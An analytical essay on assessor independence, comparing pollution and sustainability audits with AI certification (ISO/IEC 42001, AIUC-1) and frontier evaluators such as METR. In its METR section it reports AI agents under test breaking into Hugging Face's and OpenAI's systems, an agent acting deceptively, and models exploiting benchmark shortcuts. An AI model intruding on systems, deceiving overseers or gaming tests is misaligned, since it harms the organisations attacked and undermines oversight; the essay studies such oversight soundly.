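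A scheme could retrain assessment staff, mix its teams and rotate people without changing how assessors are paid. To rotate people, it would need to keep track of individuals, because a new company may send the same person, as in fisheries certification. Short and colleagues measured what happened when the same person returned, whereas Gujarat's old three-year limit applied to companies. Rotation also costs money, because people who already know a factory can audit it faster, as several managers of auditing companies told Short and colleagues.

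### When it pays to soften a report

Suppose that an assessor can win extra future fees by softening a report, but will lose a larger sum if someone finds out. If it cares only about money, it gains by softening the report when

extra future fees > chance of detection × loss if caught.

In an invented example, an auditor earns $50,000 in extra fees by softening a report and loses $500,000 if it is caught. Softening the report is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 50,000 / 500,000, or 10%.

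Back-checks can raise the chance of detection well above 10%, especially for an assessor that cheats often. If 20% of reports get a back-check and back-checks always expose softened reports, an assessor that softens one report has a 20% chance of being caught. One that softens ten has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A back-checker has far fewer chances to catch a small AI assessor that audits only one or two developers a year.

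The calculation also assumes that an assessor loses the $500,000 whenever someone catches it. This is doubtful in a young field with few assessors. If an accreditor with five equally busy assessors expels one, the other four would each have to take on 25% more work. The MSC was in roughly this position in 2001, when it had five accredited assessors by Auld and Renckens's count. If the accreditor would expel an assessor in only one of every four proven cases, the expected loss falls to $125,000, and the chance of detection has to reach 40% to make softening the report unprofitable. If it would do so in fewer than one case in ten, softening the report is profitable even when detection is certain.

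Expulsion may also hurt the people responsible less than it hurts the company, because a rival may quickly hire them when specialists are scarce. But an assessor with few competitors may have a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this, but they doubt that reputation is enough without regulation, citing recent problems at American credit rating agencies, which also work in a concentrated market.

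Paying assessors according to their accuracy may suit a small field better than expelling the inaccurate ones. In Gujarat, the least accurate assessors earned a third less per audit than the most accurate ones but could keep working, so the scheme lost no capacity. An accreditor could impose such a penalty much more often than expulsion. With only five assessors, however, it would make more sense to tie pay to a fixed level of accuracy than to rank them against one another, since ranking would penalize someone even if all five were accurate.

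Paying assessors for accuracy still requires competent people to do the back-checks. Gujarat had engineering colleges that knew the work because they already audited the most polluting plants. They could not audit the plants in the trial, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. A new field may not have a second group like this. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, back-checkers might begin to collude with assessors after more than two years.

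### Gujarat after the trial

The Board adopted much of the new arrangement across the state. 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the trial, says the revised scheme dates from January 2015 and includes random allocation of assessors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts. According to J-PAL, software has chosen the assessors since March 2015, so neither assessors nor the regulator's officials can influence who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. Neither account mentions paying assessors for accuracy, and J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, describes the changes as "part of those tested". We therefore can't assume that the statewide scheme also cut false reports by 80%.

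India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later found serious weaknesses in the scheme. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, covers audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. Some air readings in the reports did not match those from the Board's inspections or from continuous monitors. Only six reports estimated a unit's total pollution emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The Board had not asked the assessors about the missing figures. The reports were also not public, although the state government said it would consider publishing them.

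Pollution changes from day to day, so the mismatched readings do not prove that assessors lied. CAG has stronger evidence about what the Board did with the reports. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the Board's 728 posts, although the number of industries the Board had to supervise had more than tripled in about a decade. Random assignment can improve the reports a regulator receives, but the regulator still needs staff to read them.

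National rules now go in the same direction. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment of environmental assessors to projects, and bars them from auditing their own earlier work or a business in which they have a financial interest. It leaves fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the assessed party, among an assessor's tasks, which is not entirely consistent with random assignment. They treat unauthorised disclosure of confidential information about a project as misconduct. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the assessors' credibility.

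### Why sustainability schemes kept the fee

FSC did not adopt Counsell's plan for it to collect the fees itself, and RSPO's task force made no progress on the question. Some partial alternatives are in use, such as Fairtrade's single assessor. The brands in Short and colleagues' study often paid for audits of their suppliers. A government can also do the inspections itself, as with American nursing homes. But Raji and colleagues found that public agencies with limited capacity tend to wait for a complaint or a warning sign instead of inspecting everyone.

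Dogui, Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2014), in *Audit fees and auditor independence*, suggest why direct payment persists. They interviewed 36 professionals involved in certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Most defended the existing system, arguing that contracts and ethical codes protect independence, that assessment staff stay out of price negotiations, and that the client pays for the audit whether or not it gets the certificate.

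The last of these arguments is only partly convincing, because a client that fails an audit may hire a different auditor next time. Dogui and colleagues also found that assessment staff often adapted their behaviour to a client's size and economic situation. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a small workshop doesn't need the paperwork of a refinery, but a company in financial trouble should not get an easier audit. The interviewees also worked within the system they were defending, so their support for it is not very surprising.

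Assessors may object less than Counsell expected. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new arrangement than the researchers could use, probably because it paid well. This suggests that a generous fixed fee could reduce assessors' resistance.

The assessed parties may be harder to persuade. Industry in Gujarat had sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the Board did not follow up on the reports. By the time of the experiment, according to 3ie, industry, assessors and the regulator broadly agreed that the old system was not working. Even so, the law gave the plants little choice. By contrast, a palm oil grower that disliked its assigned assessor or the fixed fee could leave RSPO, and a forest manager could give up its FSC certificate. Schemes that want to grow therefore have a reason to let their customers keep choosing their assessors.

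A pool run by the standard setter would also make assessors dependent on the standard setter instead of the companies they assess, so they might hesitate to criticise the standard or to fail too many companies. In the Gujarat trial, the researchers who raised the money and assigned the assessors had no commercial interest in whether a plant passed. A permanent scheme, including the shared funds that some people propose for AI assessors, would need someone similarly neutral in that role.

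Random assignment helps because it stops the organisation that runs the pool from giving the best clients to its favourites. But that organisation may still decide who enters the pool and how much each audit pays. Random assignment also works less well when there are few assessors. If three of five assessors have recently worked for the company that needs an audit, only two are left to draw from.

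## Commercial AI certification: assessors who depend on the author of the standard

A company can get a certificate for its AI much as a fishery or forest manager does, by choosing and paying an assessor. Two options in late 2026 are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds). Several firms sell audits for both. Outside accreditors decide who may certify against ISO/IEC 42001, but the company that wrote AIUC-1 also picks the firms that may audit against it, as FSC did before 2005.

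### An international standard with outside accreditors

ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, requires an organisation to have policies, clear responsibilities, a process for managing risks, and records. A certificate is therefore weak evidence about how any particular AI system behaves. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that a company can have excellent documentation and still use a hiring model that produces biased results. The point is sound, although Brown's company, BABL AI, sells audits and may gain if buyers want more than ISO/IEC 42001 offers.

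ISO and IEC are international organisations whose members each represent a country. The members nominate experts, many from industry, to draft the standards and then vote on them, so no single company or country controls the text. ISO does not admit assessors or issue certificates.

National accreditors, including ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and NABCB in India, accredit the assessors. ISO/IEC 17021 sets general requirements for organisations that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist for reviewing an applicant's documents, with the ISO/IEC 42006 requirements added in red. The applicant fills in its part and NABCB's team completes the rest. Accreditors can adapt a form quickly,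 but finding staff who can tell whether an assessor understands AI is harder.

ISO/IEC 17021 bars assessors from selling consultancy on management systems and requires someone outside the audit team to decide on each certificate. Coalfire Certification, which ANAB accredits, says it also has an outside committee that can make decisions affecting the business to protect its impartiality. But the assessed party still chooses and pays the assessor.

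The general rules of the accreditor IAS (2023) require an applicant to have at least one certified customer in each field for which it seeks accreditation. A new assessor therefore has to issue its first certificates before IAS accredits it for that work. The MSC had the same problem at its start.

Accreditors keep separate lists, so it is hard to count the assessors accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 worldwide, but new ones were still joining in 2026. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reported one accounting firm's accreditation in July. ANAB lists ControlCase Assessments as an applicant, with an entry for ISO/IEC 42001 dated March 2025. If ControlCase has been waiting since then, accreditation can take well over a year, which a small new firm might struggle to afford.

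ANAB also has some ties to the standards world, since it belongs to ANSI, the American member of ISO, somewhat as ASI belongs to FSC. But ANSI has only one vote among many in ISO, so it has less control over ISO/IEC 42001 than FSC has over its own standard. ANAB sells an $825 course on ISO/IEC 42006, which may help new assessors qualify, but ANAB would have a conflict of interest if buying the course made approval any easier.

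### BSI as publisher and assessor

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is Britain's national standards body and also runs a certification business. BSI published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001, certified companies including KPMG Australia against it, and then published ISO/IEC 42006 for assessors who do such certification.

With that release, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that AI developers provided many of the services, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard*. Developers that assess AI have an obvious conflict of interest, but BSI also benefits if buyers insist on accredited assessors, because it is already accredited and many of its smaller competitors presumably are not.

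BSI's main stated safeguard in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* is its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 by ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor RvA. Accreditation also requires BSI to follow the limits on consultancy. ANAB lists a separate company, BSI Assurance UK Limited, so there is some organisational separation within the BSI group. Customers may still assume that the publisher's own auditors know best what the standard means.

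This gives BSI a commercial advantage but little power over other assessors, because it does not decide whether they may certify. A more serious worry is that BSI might favour standards that create a lot of paid auditing. Voting at ISO limits what BSI can do alone, but other national bodies with certification businesses may also favour such standards. There is no public evidence that BSI's commercial interests changed either standard or the result of any audit.

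### AIUC-1: one company in several roles

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding. Its investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Goldman 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). AIUC's founding team also has a background at Anthropic. These connections matter less than they would for an organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models, because AIUC certifies agents, not the frontier models underneath them.

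AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, which cover subjects such as security, reliability and data privacy. Firms that sell AI agents contributed to it, including UiPath and ElevenLabs, which gave technical input according to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security products. These firms may have used their knowledge to make the controls more practical, but they also have an interest in controls that their own products can pass.

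*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), an article from the assessor Schellman, describes how certification works. AIUC's own team and the customer first carry out a gap assessment to find where the customer falls short. Once the customer has fixed the gaps, AIUC attacks the customer's AI agent in realistic scenarios to see whether it leaks data, invents answers, misuses its tools or obeys malicious instructions hidden in its input. Schellman or another assessor then examines the evidence on the customer's controls. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

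A fishery can also get a confidential pre-audit before it seeks the MSC label. But AIUC wrote the standard, helps the customer prepare, tests the product and decides whether it passes. AIUC may find it awkward to fail a customer that has followed all of AIUC's advice. The ban on consultancy in ISO/IEC 17021 is meant to prevent this.

AIUC also accredits the assessors. Schellman, the first assessor that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, became AIUC's first in February 2026. Sensiba, an accounting firm, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as others, and BSI now also sells audits of customers' controls. AIUC admitted Sensiba provisionally, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on November 4. A provisional stage is sensible because it lets AIUC see an assessor's work before fully approving the assessor.

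An assessor that wants to keep this business has little reason to criticise AIUC-1 or dispute AIUC's reading of it. Schellman promotes its relationship with AIUC as a partnership, and also says it has no conflicts of interest because it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. Staying out of consultancy removes one conflict, but Schellman still relies on AIUC for admission and on customers for fees. Assessing can also be hard to separate from advising. Sensiba says on its sales page that customers work with an assessor throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps.

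Customers also have considerable influence. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the customer decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A certificate may cover something different from what a buyer uses. Documents alone can be enough for some controls on safety and society. The customer also picks the assessor, and assessors compete for repeat business. But the customer cannot seek an easier technical test elsewhere, because only AIUC runs the tests.

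The field is also small enough that a company seeking certification may sell its products to the kinds of firms that assess it. In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026) announced that its AI agents had received AIUC-1 certification after an audit by Schellman. Fieldguide sells these agents to accounting and advisory firms, and several of AIUC's assessors are accounting firms. This overlap would be a good reason to have a different kind of firm repeat part of the audit, though it does not suggest that Schellman was lenient.

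### Whether insurance keeps AIUC honest

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. Its founders argue that this gives it a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if the agents it certified caused expensive accidents. Most assessors don't take on this financial risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 assessor, for example, may lose its reputation over a bad certificate, but it doesn't normally pay for the damage.

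*AI Frontiers' Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues for requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, because insurers would have their own capital at stake and so would assess risks more carefully than hired auditors. In AIUC's case, most of the capital at stake seems to belong to someone else. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies that a licensed insurer issues, and Beazley is one company named as a backer. AIUC earns a commission on each policy and a contingent commission, a bonus that typically depends on how profitable the policies are.

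An invented example shows why this matters. A customer pays $100,000 a year for a policy. AIUC gets a $10,000 commission, plus $5,000 if there is no claim, and a claim would cost the insurer $1 million. If *p* is the chance of a claim, then on average

AIUC earns 10,000 + 5,000 × (1 − *p*)

the insurer earns 85,000 − 995,000 × *p*.

The insurer loses money on average once the chance of a claim exceeds about 8.5%, but AIUC makes at least $10,000 even if a claim is certain. Insurers usually calculate such bonuses across many policies, and AIUC would probably lose its backing if it kept approving dangerous agents. The threat of losing Beazley's support may therefore be a stronger safeguard than AIUC's own exposure to losses, if the insurer looks closely at how AIUC tests agents.

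Insurance is also optional, so if a certified company doesn't buy a policy, AIUC has no insurance income at risk from a lenient decision. When a company does buy one, the certificate helps to sell it. Goldman reports that the founders think certified agents should get better insurance terms, so AIUC can earn from both the certificate and the policy. An insurer also mostly cares about harms that lead to claims, so it would lose nothing if an agent slightly misled thousands of people and none of them sued.

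On July 22, 2026, AIUC submitted a *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. In it, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance and said it had kept its recommendations "vendor-neutral" for that reason. It pointed to the external assessors who examine customers' controls. It also said that a bank should be able to use other frameworks, that a certificate does not guarantee safety, and that assessors' conflicts of interest should be transparent. The AIUC-1 requirements are in a public registry, so outsiders can at least examine the standard itself.

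The same response warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", in which many users trust the same mistaken result. AIUC-1 has this weakness because one company, AIUC, runs the technical tests behind every certificate. If those tests miss a type of attack, adding more assessors will not help much, because they examine other evidence. The quarterly retests could catch an agent that has got worse, but they are not back-checks, because AIUC is repeating its own work.

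### What the accountants add

On October 19, 2026, AIUC announced a joint offering with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used examination in which licensed accountants check a company's controls over its information systems.

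The accountants are subject to checks that AIUC does not control. State boards license them, and the AICPA runs a peer review programme in which accountants examine other firms' work. The AICPA has given peer reviewers guidance on risks in SOC 2 work, according to its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. SOC 2 could benefit from this scrutiny, since Zeltser says that assessors promising "fast and easy" reports have threatened its credibility. A peer reviewer could catch an accountant who accepted poor evidence for the SOC 2 part. It is less clear that anyone outside AIUC would catch a mistake in AIUC's technical tests.

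The AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 criteria, also has its own interests. In *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), the AICPA and CPA Canada promoted AI assurance as work for their members. In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on changing the SOC 2 criteria, as Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. AIUC has power over its assessors because it admits them, but the AICPA has to keep its members happy, and many of them sell SOC 2 audits, so the risk in SOC 2 is that assessors will influence the standard setter.

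In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, called the joint offering a promising step but said that good methods cannot guarantee credible results without independent assessors. Desai was criticising a White House accord that calls for AI companies to use outside assessors but does not define who qualifies. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality review. Schellman already sells accredited audits, so it would probably do well under such rules, but they would also bring more scrutiny of its relationship with AIUC.

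Brown thinks that the AI field should borrow accountancy's rules on independence instead of inventing its own. The international standard ISAE 3000 already covers audits of subjects other than past financial results. It requires the practitioner to be independent of the organisation responsible for the subject under review, and to judge that subject against suitable criteria. Brown thinks AI mostly lacks such criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires outside audits of very large online platforms, provides some evidence of this. Large accounting firms could check whether platforms had followed their procedures, but there were hardly any agreed criteria for how an algorithm should behave, so each firm developed its own.

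Assessors that write their own criteria don't depend on a standard setter, but their results are hard to compare. AIUC-1 offers useful common criteria for agents. Established audit firms already know how to audit, and they accept AIUC's control over admission because AIUC gives them criteria to audit against.

### Credentials for individual auditors

Professional associations also sell credentials to individuals. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers the AAIA, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers the AIGP. BABL AI offers a certification for AI and algorithm auditors, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training. AI CERTs and the Institute of Internal Auditors have launched a certificate in "AI Enabled Coordinated Assurance", but it teaches auditors to use AI in their work, not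 to audit AI systems.

These credentials could let assessment staff learn the basics outside the labs. Faveri and colleagues fear that competition between associations will lower the requirements. However, an association with a good reputation has some reason to keep its exam difficult, because a credential soon loses its value if everyone can get it.

There is no good evidence yet of which pressure is stronger. Falling prices or rising pass rates would be suggestive, but pass rates could also rise because candidates are better prepared. It would be more useful to compare audits by credentialed and other staff, using back-checks to see who misses more. Short and colleagues' factory study suggests that good training helps, but an exam on AI governance may help much less when an assessor has to decide whether an agent resists a new kind of attack. Brown notes that people with the technical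 skills often lack training in assurance, while trained auditors often lack the technical skills.

### Which is closest to the early FSC

| | FSC before 2005 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setter | FSC | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Who admits assessors | FSC | National and other outside accreditors | AIUC |
| Who picks the assessor | Forest manager | Assessed company | Assessed company |
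| Who issues the certificate | Assessor | Assessor | AIUC |

AIUC-1 is by far the closest parallel to FSC, and AIUC has more control than FSC had because it also runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. AIUC's assessors have all three ties that make new assessors dependent: they need AIUC's approval, they compete for customers' fees, and several of them also certify against ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer who asks for both certificates may get two opinions from one firm. ISO/IEC 42001 assessors also depend on customers' fees and draw on the same scarce specialists, but ISO and IEC, which wrote their standard, cannot expel them.

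An outsider who doubts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can complain to the body that accredited the assessor. AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor, because AIUC runs the scheme on its own authority. If someone challenged an AIUC-1 certificate, AIUC would be reviewing its own decision about an assessor it had approved.

These conflicts of interest are all documented, but there is no public evidence that they have led AIUC or any of its assessors to soften a verdict. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because AIUC-1 is young and FSC had been certifying forests for years before Counsell and Loraas collected their case studies. To check for softened verdicts, outsiders would need to see failed tests, conditions attached to certificates and the results of independent back-checks.

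AIUC could give up accrediting assessors more easily than FSC did. FSC had to create a new company to do it, but AIUC could hand the job to ANAB, which already accredits Schellman, BSI and Coalfire for other work. ANAB would still need people who understand attacks on AI agents, and AIUC employs some of the few who do.

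## Frontier AI evaluators: access, money and staff from the labs

AIUC tests agents that companies build on frontier models. A small group of organisations tests the frontier models themselves, often before release. They include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They publish findings instead of certificates, and no accreditor approves them. An evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, and the developer can refuse the next time.

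METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are, in its words, "on track to lose control" of their AI agents. In the summer of 2026 it investigated a serious incident at OpenAI, and its report describes the terms it worked under as well as its findings.

### An investigation at OpenAI's invitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 28 METR called for outside researchers to investigate such incidents. It wanted AI companies to log them systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The next day METR and OpenAI, who had presumably been talking already, agreed on an investigation, and it began at OpenAI's offices that evening.

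Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could and could not do in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, took part as a METR contractor. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the evidence and pointed out gaps in it.

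At first OpenAI gave the evaluators about 285 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. By the third visit they had about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data.

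Investigators who get their evidence from the assessed party need a way to check whether it is complete. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good check on the data for the period they examined, but it did not cover anything outside that period.

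OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13. This excluded related behaviour during training, which had been going on since May, and a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, but answering yes would shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's models.

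METR had published its proposal a day earlier, so outsiders can compare what it wanted to examine with what it could. The agreement left out three of the proposed topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators therefore looked closely at what the agents did, but much less at what OpenAI had done to cause or prevent it. Time may have been one reason, since seven questions were already a lot for a two-day visit.

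OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version for OpenAI had more than 100. It also commented on the report's tone and emphasis, and the investigators made some changes in response. But the report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Other evaluators would do well to include the same statement. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, the investigators could at least have told readers that something was missing.

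In a footnote, the investigators admit that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They explain that METR "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". An assessor can therefore feel pressure to please the company it assesses even when it charges no fee. Redwood may feel less of this pressure, since one of its members had said that losing such relationships would not threaten its existence.

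OpenAI's separate account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, notes that the outside assessment informed its analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so their involvement is not an endorsement of it.

Nobody had a formal way to challenge the investigation's terms. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" while taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

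### Free credits and the choice of model

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Most of the agents' records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search and summarise them. They were also investigating Sol, which had run about 5% of the agents in the attack.

Stan (2026) wrote in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI's credits paid for the inquiry into its own agents. This is true of the computing, but METR could have paid the $400,000 itself. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so the computing would have taken less than 1% of that.

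Even if METR had paid the bill, it would still have depended on OpenAI in other ways. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit for Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute and switched off safety filters that had interfered with the analysis. An ordinary customer might not have got either concession.

The choice of model was a bigger problem than the money. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly. They did not notice it lying to them, but could not rule it out. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, called it a paradox that investigating powerful AI may require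 relying on AI.

A rival company's model would not have had the same conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to give it confidential records. An open-weight model run on OpenAI's own machines might have avoided both problems, if it was capable enough. Having a different model reanalyze even a small sample would have given some idea of how much Sol had biased the results.

METR also uses free computing for its ordinary research and engineering. A theft in March 2026 revealed the scale of this. Attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models and used $600,000 of credits that METR was not paying for, and nobody noticed for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026).

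### Money and staff

METR has a fairly strict funding policy. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it accepts free tokens. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In its public summary on conflicts of interest, METR promises to reduce them where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. The Hugging Face report did disclose the credits and the concern about relationships.

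METR's rule on donations used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes gave this as one example of METR's conflicting incentives. The tighter rule suggests that a young evaluator can become less dependent as it finds other donors.

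OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free credits or both, and some decline it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that payment never depends on the results. But an assessor may still worry about being hired again, as with ISO 14001 audits. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as assessors, but neither document says which of them it paid.

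Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is less strict than METR about ties to AI labs. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with government agencies and large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. It created a leading mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. A company that helps create a test may gain an advantage on it, even if nobody interferes with the scoring.

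The government institutes have public funding, so they do not need to keep a lab as a paying customer. They still need labs to give them access, as AISI found when it could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5. They are also connected to the private evaluators. AISI is one of METR's funders and partners, so agreement between the two about a model is not fully independent confirmation. METR also has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI rules.

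Evaluators and labs also recruit from the same small group of people. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Barnes had also worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. Former lab staff know how labs train and test models, but they may also share the labs' assumptions about which risks matter.

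Labs can also hire evaluators' staff. Barnes described recruitment as METR's main constraint and complained about "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. METR now advertises base salaries competitive with those at top labs, which should make its staff less tempted to leave. But labs may pay much of their compensation in shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer. METR's ban on donations does not address the risk of losing staff to labs.

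### Evaluators as standard setters

Evaluators also help write the rules for evaluation. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, the AI research nonprofit Transluce, the product-testing company UL Solutions and AIUC co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that recommends rules for auditors. METR has also contributed to STREAM and AEF-1, two standards for evaluation methods.

Besides influencing testing methods, METR helped propose frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Most major developers have adopted such policies. METR has since reviewed parts of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes. It may be slow to notice flaws in an approach it helped design, although it also knows better than most what the approach was meant to achieve.

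Evaluators may also write standards that fit the tests they already know how to run, which could make it hard for a newcomer with a different method to qualify. There is no sign that this has happened, and in such a small field it would be foolish to exclude the people with the most practical experience. But standards bodies could reduce the risk by including people who don't sell or conduct evaluations, and by publishing the interests of everyone who helps write the standards.

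### Guidance from labs and governments

The developers being assessed have also written guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, whose 2025 report describes three possible jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's internal work, for example by repeating tests. They can test the developer's safety claims with their own methods. Or they can supply expertise that the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

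Much of the report's advice is sensible. Reviewers should ask whether a test measures a dangerous ability or just general knowledge, and should notice when a developer treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. The report says developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary", which protects secrets but may keep an assessor from discovering what it should have asked for. It also allows the developer's own staff to take part in open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original tests. Their involvement may improve the developer's work, but it does not give the public an outside opinion.

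The Forum lists independence of judgement among the features of an effective assessment and calls for sustainable funding and a way to accredit assessors. It does not say who should pay assessors or which conflicts of interest should disqualify them.

OpenAI's more technical guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), asks evaluators to state exactly what claim their test supports and how they checked that the result was valid. A high score may be invalid because the model exploited a shortcut, for example. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when METR stopped counting successes that came from shortcuts.

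The playbook also explains that results depend on the software around a model, which gives it tools and helps it keep track of long tasks. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable, because many customers use the models through Codex and a test with weaker software could miss a dangerous ability. But the company being assessed then supplies part of the test setup. Evaluators can reduce their reliance on it by also running tests with their own software.

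OpenAI hopes that the recommendations in its playbook will inform national and international standards, but the playbook does not discuss payment or conflicts of interest. If standards bodies adopted it unchanged, an evaluator could comply fully while depending on OpenAI for all its income.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, issued its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is a manual for running existing tests that a computer can score. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members, which include institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, as well as the European Union.

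One of the guidance's most useful rules is to keep the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final result. An evaluator might adjust its instructions to the model on 70–80% of the questions and report only the score on the rest. Otherwise, the score partly reflects how well the evaluator tuned the instructions to those questions. Where one AI model grades another, the guidance recommends comparing a sample of the grades with human judgements.

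The guidance also suggests comparing early results with the scores that developers report and investigating any large differences, which can reveal a faulty setup. However, an evaluator that investigates only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to miss errors that bring its scores closer to the developer's. It should look just as hard for errors when the scores agree.

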